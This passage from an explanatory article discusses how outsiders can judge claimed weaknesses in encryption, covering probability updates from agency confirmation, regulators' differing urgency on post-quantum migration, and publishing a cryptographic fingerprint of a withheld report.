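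Even so, a mathematical attack is much easier to verify than a forecast, because anyone with the method can try it and see whether it works. Suppose the agency would confirm a true finding 80 per cent of the time and a false one 1 per cent of the time. Its confirmation would raise the probability in the earlier example from 27 per cent to about 97 per cent.

The agency has its own interest, since it wants organisations to move to newer encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that its deadlines "aren't optional", but he also told the public not to worry about their bank accounts and kept the deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the change immediately. The two agencies agreed that the weakness was real but differed on how urgently to respond, as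 one would expect of regulators who judge a danger separately from its remedy.

The remedy does not obviously favour either company. The companies asked everybody to adopt existing standards and brought forward their own adoption to the first half of 2027. The change would cost their rivals about as much as it would cost them.

Withholding the methods is reasonable while vulnerable systems remain in use, but it prevents independent cryptographers from judging how serious the weaknesses are. The company can write up its findings in a secret document and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When the company later releases the document, outsiders can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published. Until then, they can't check whether the findings are true.
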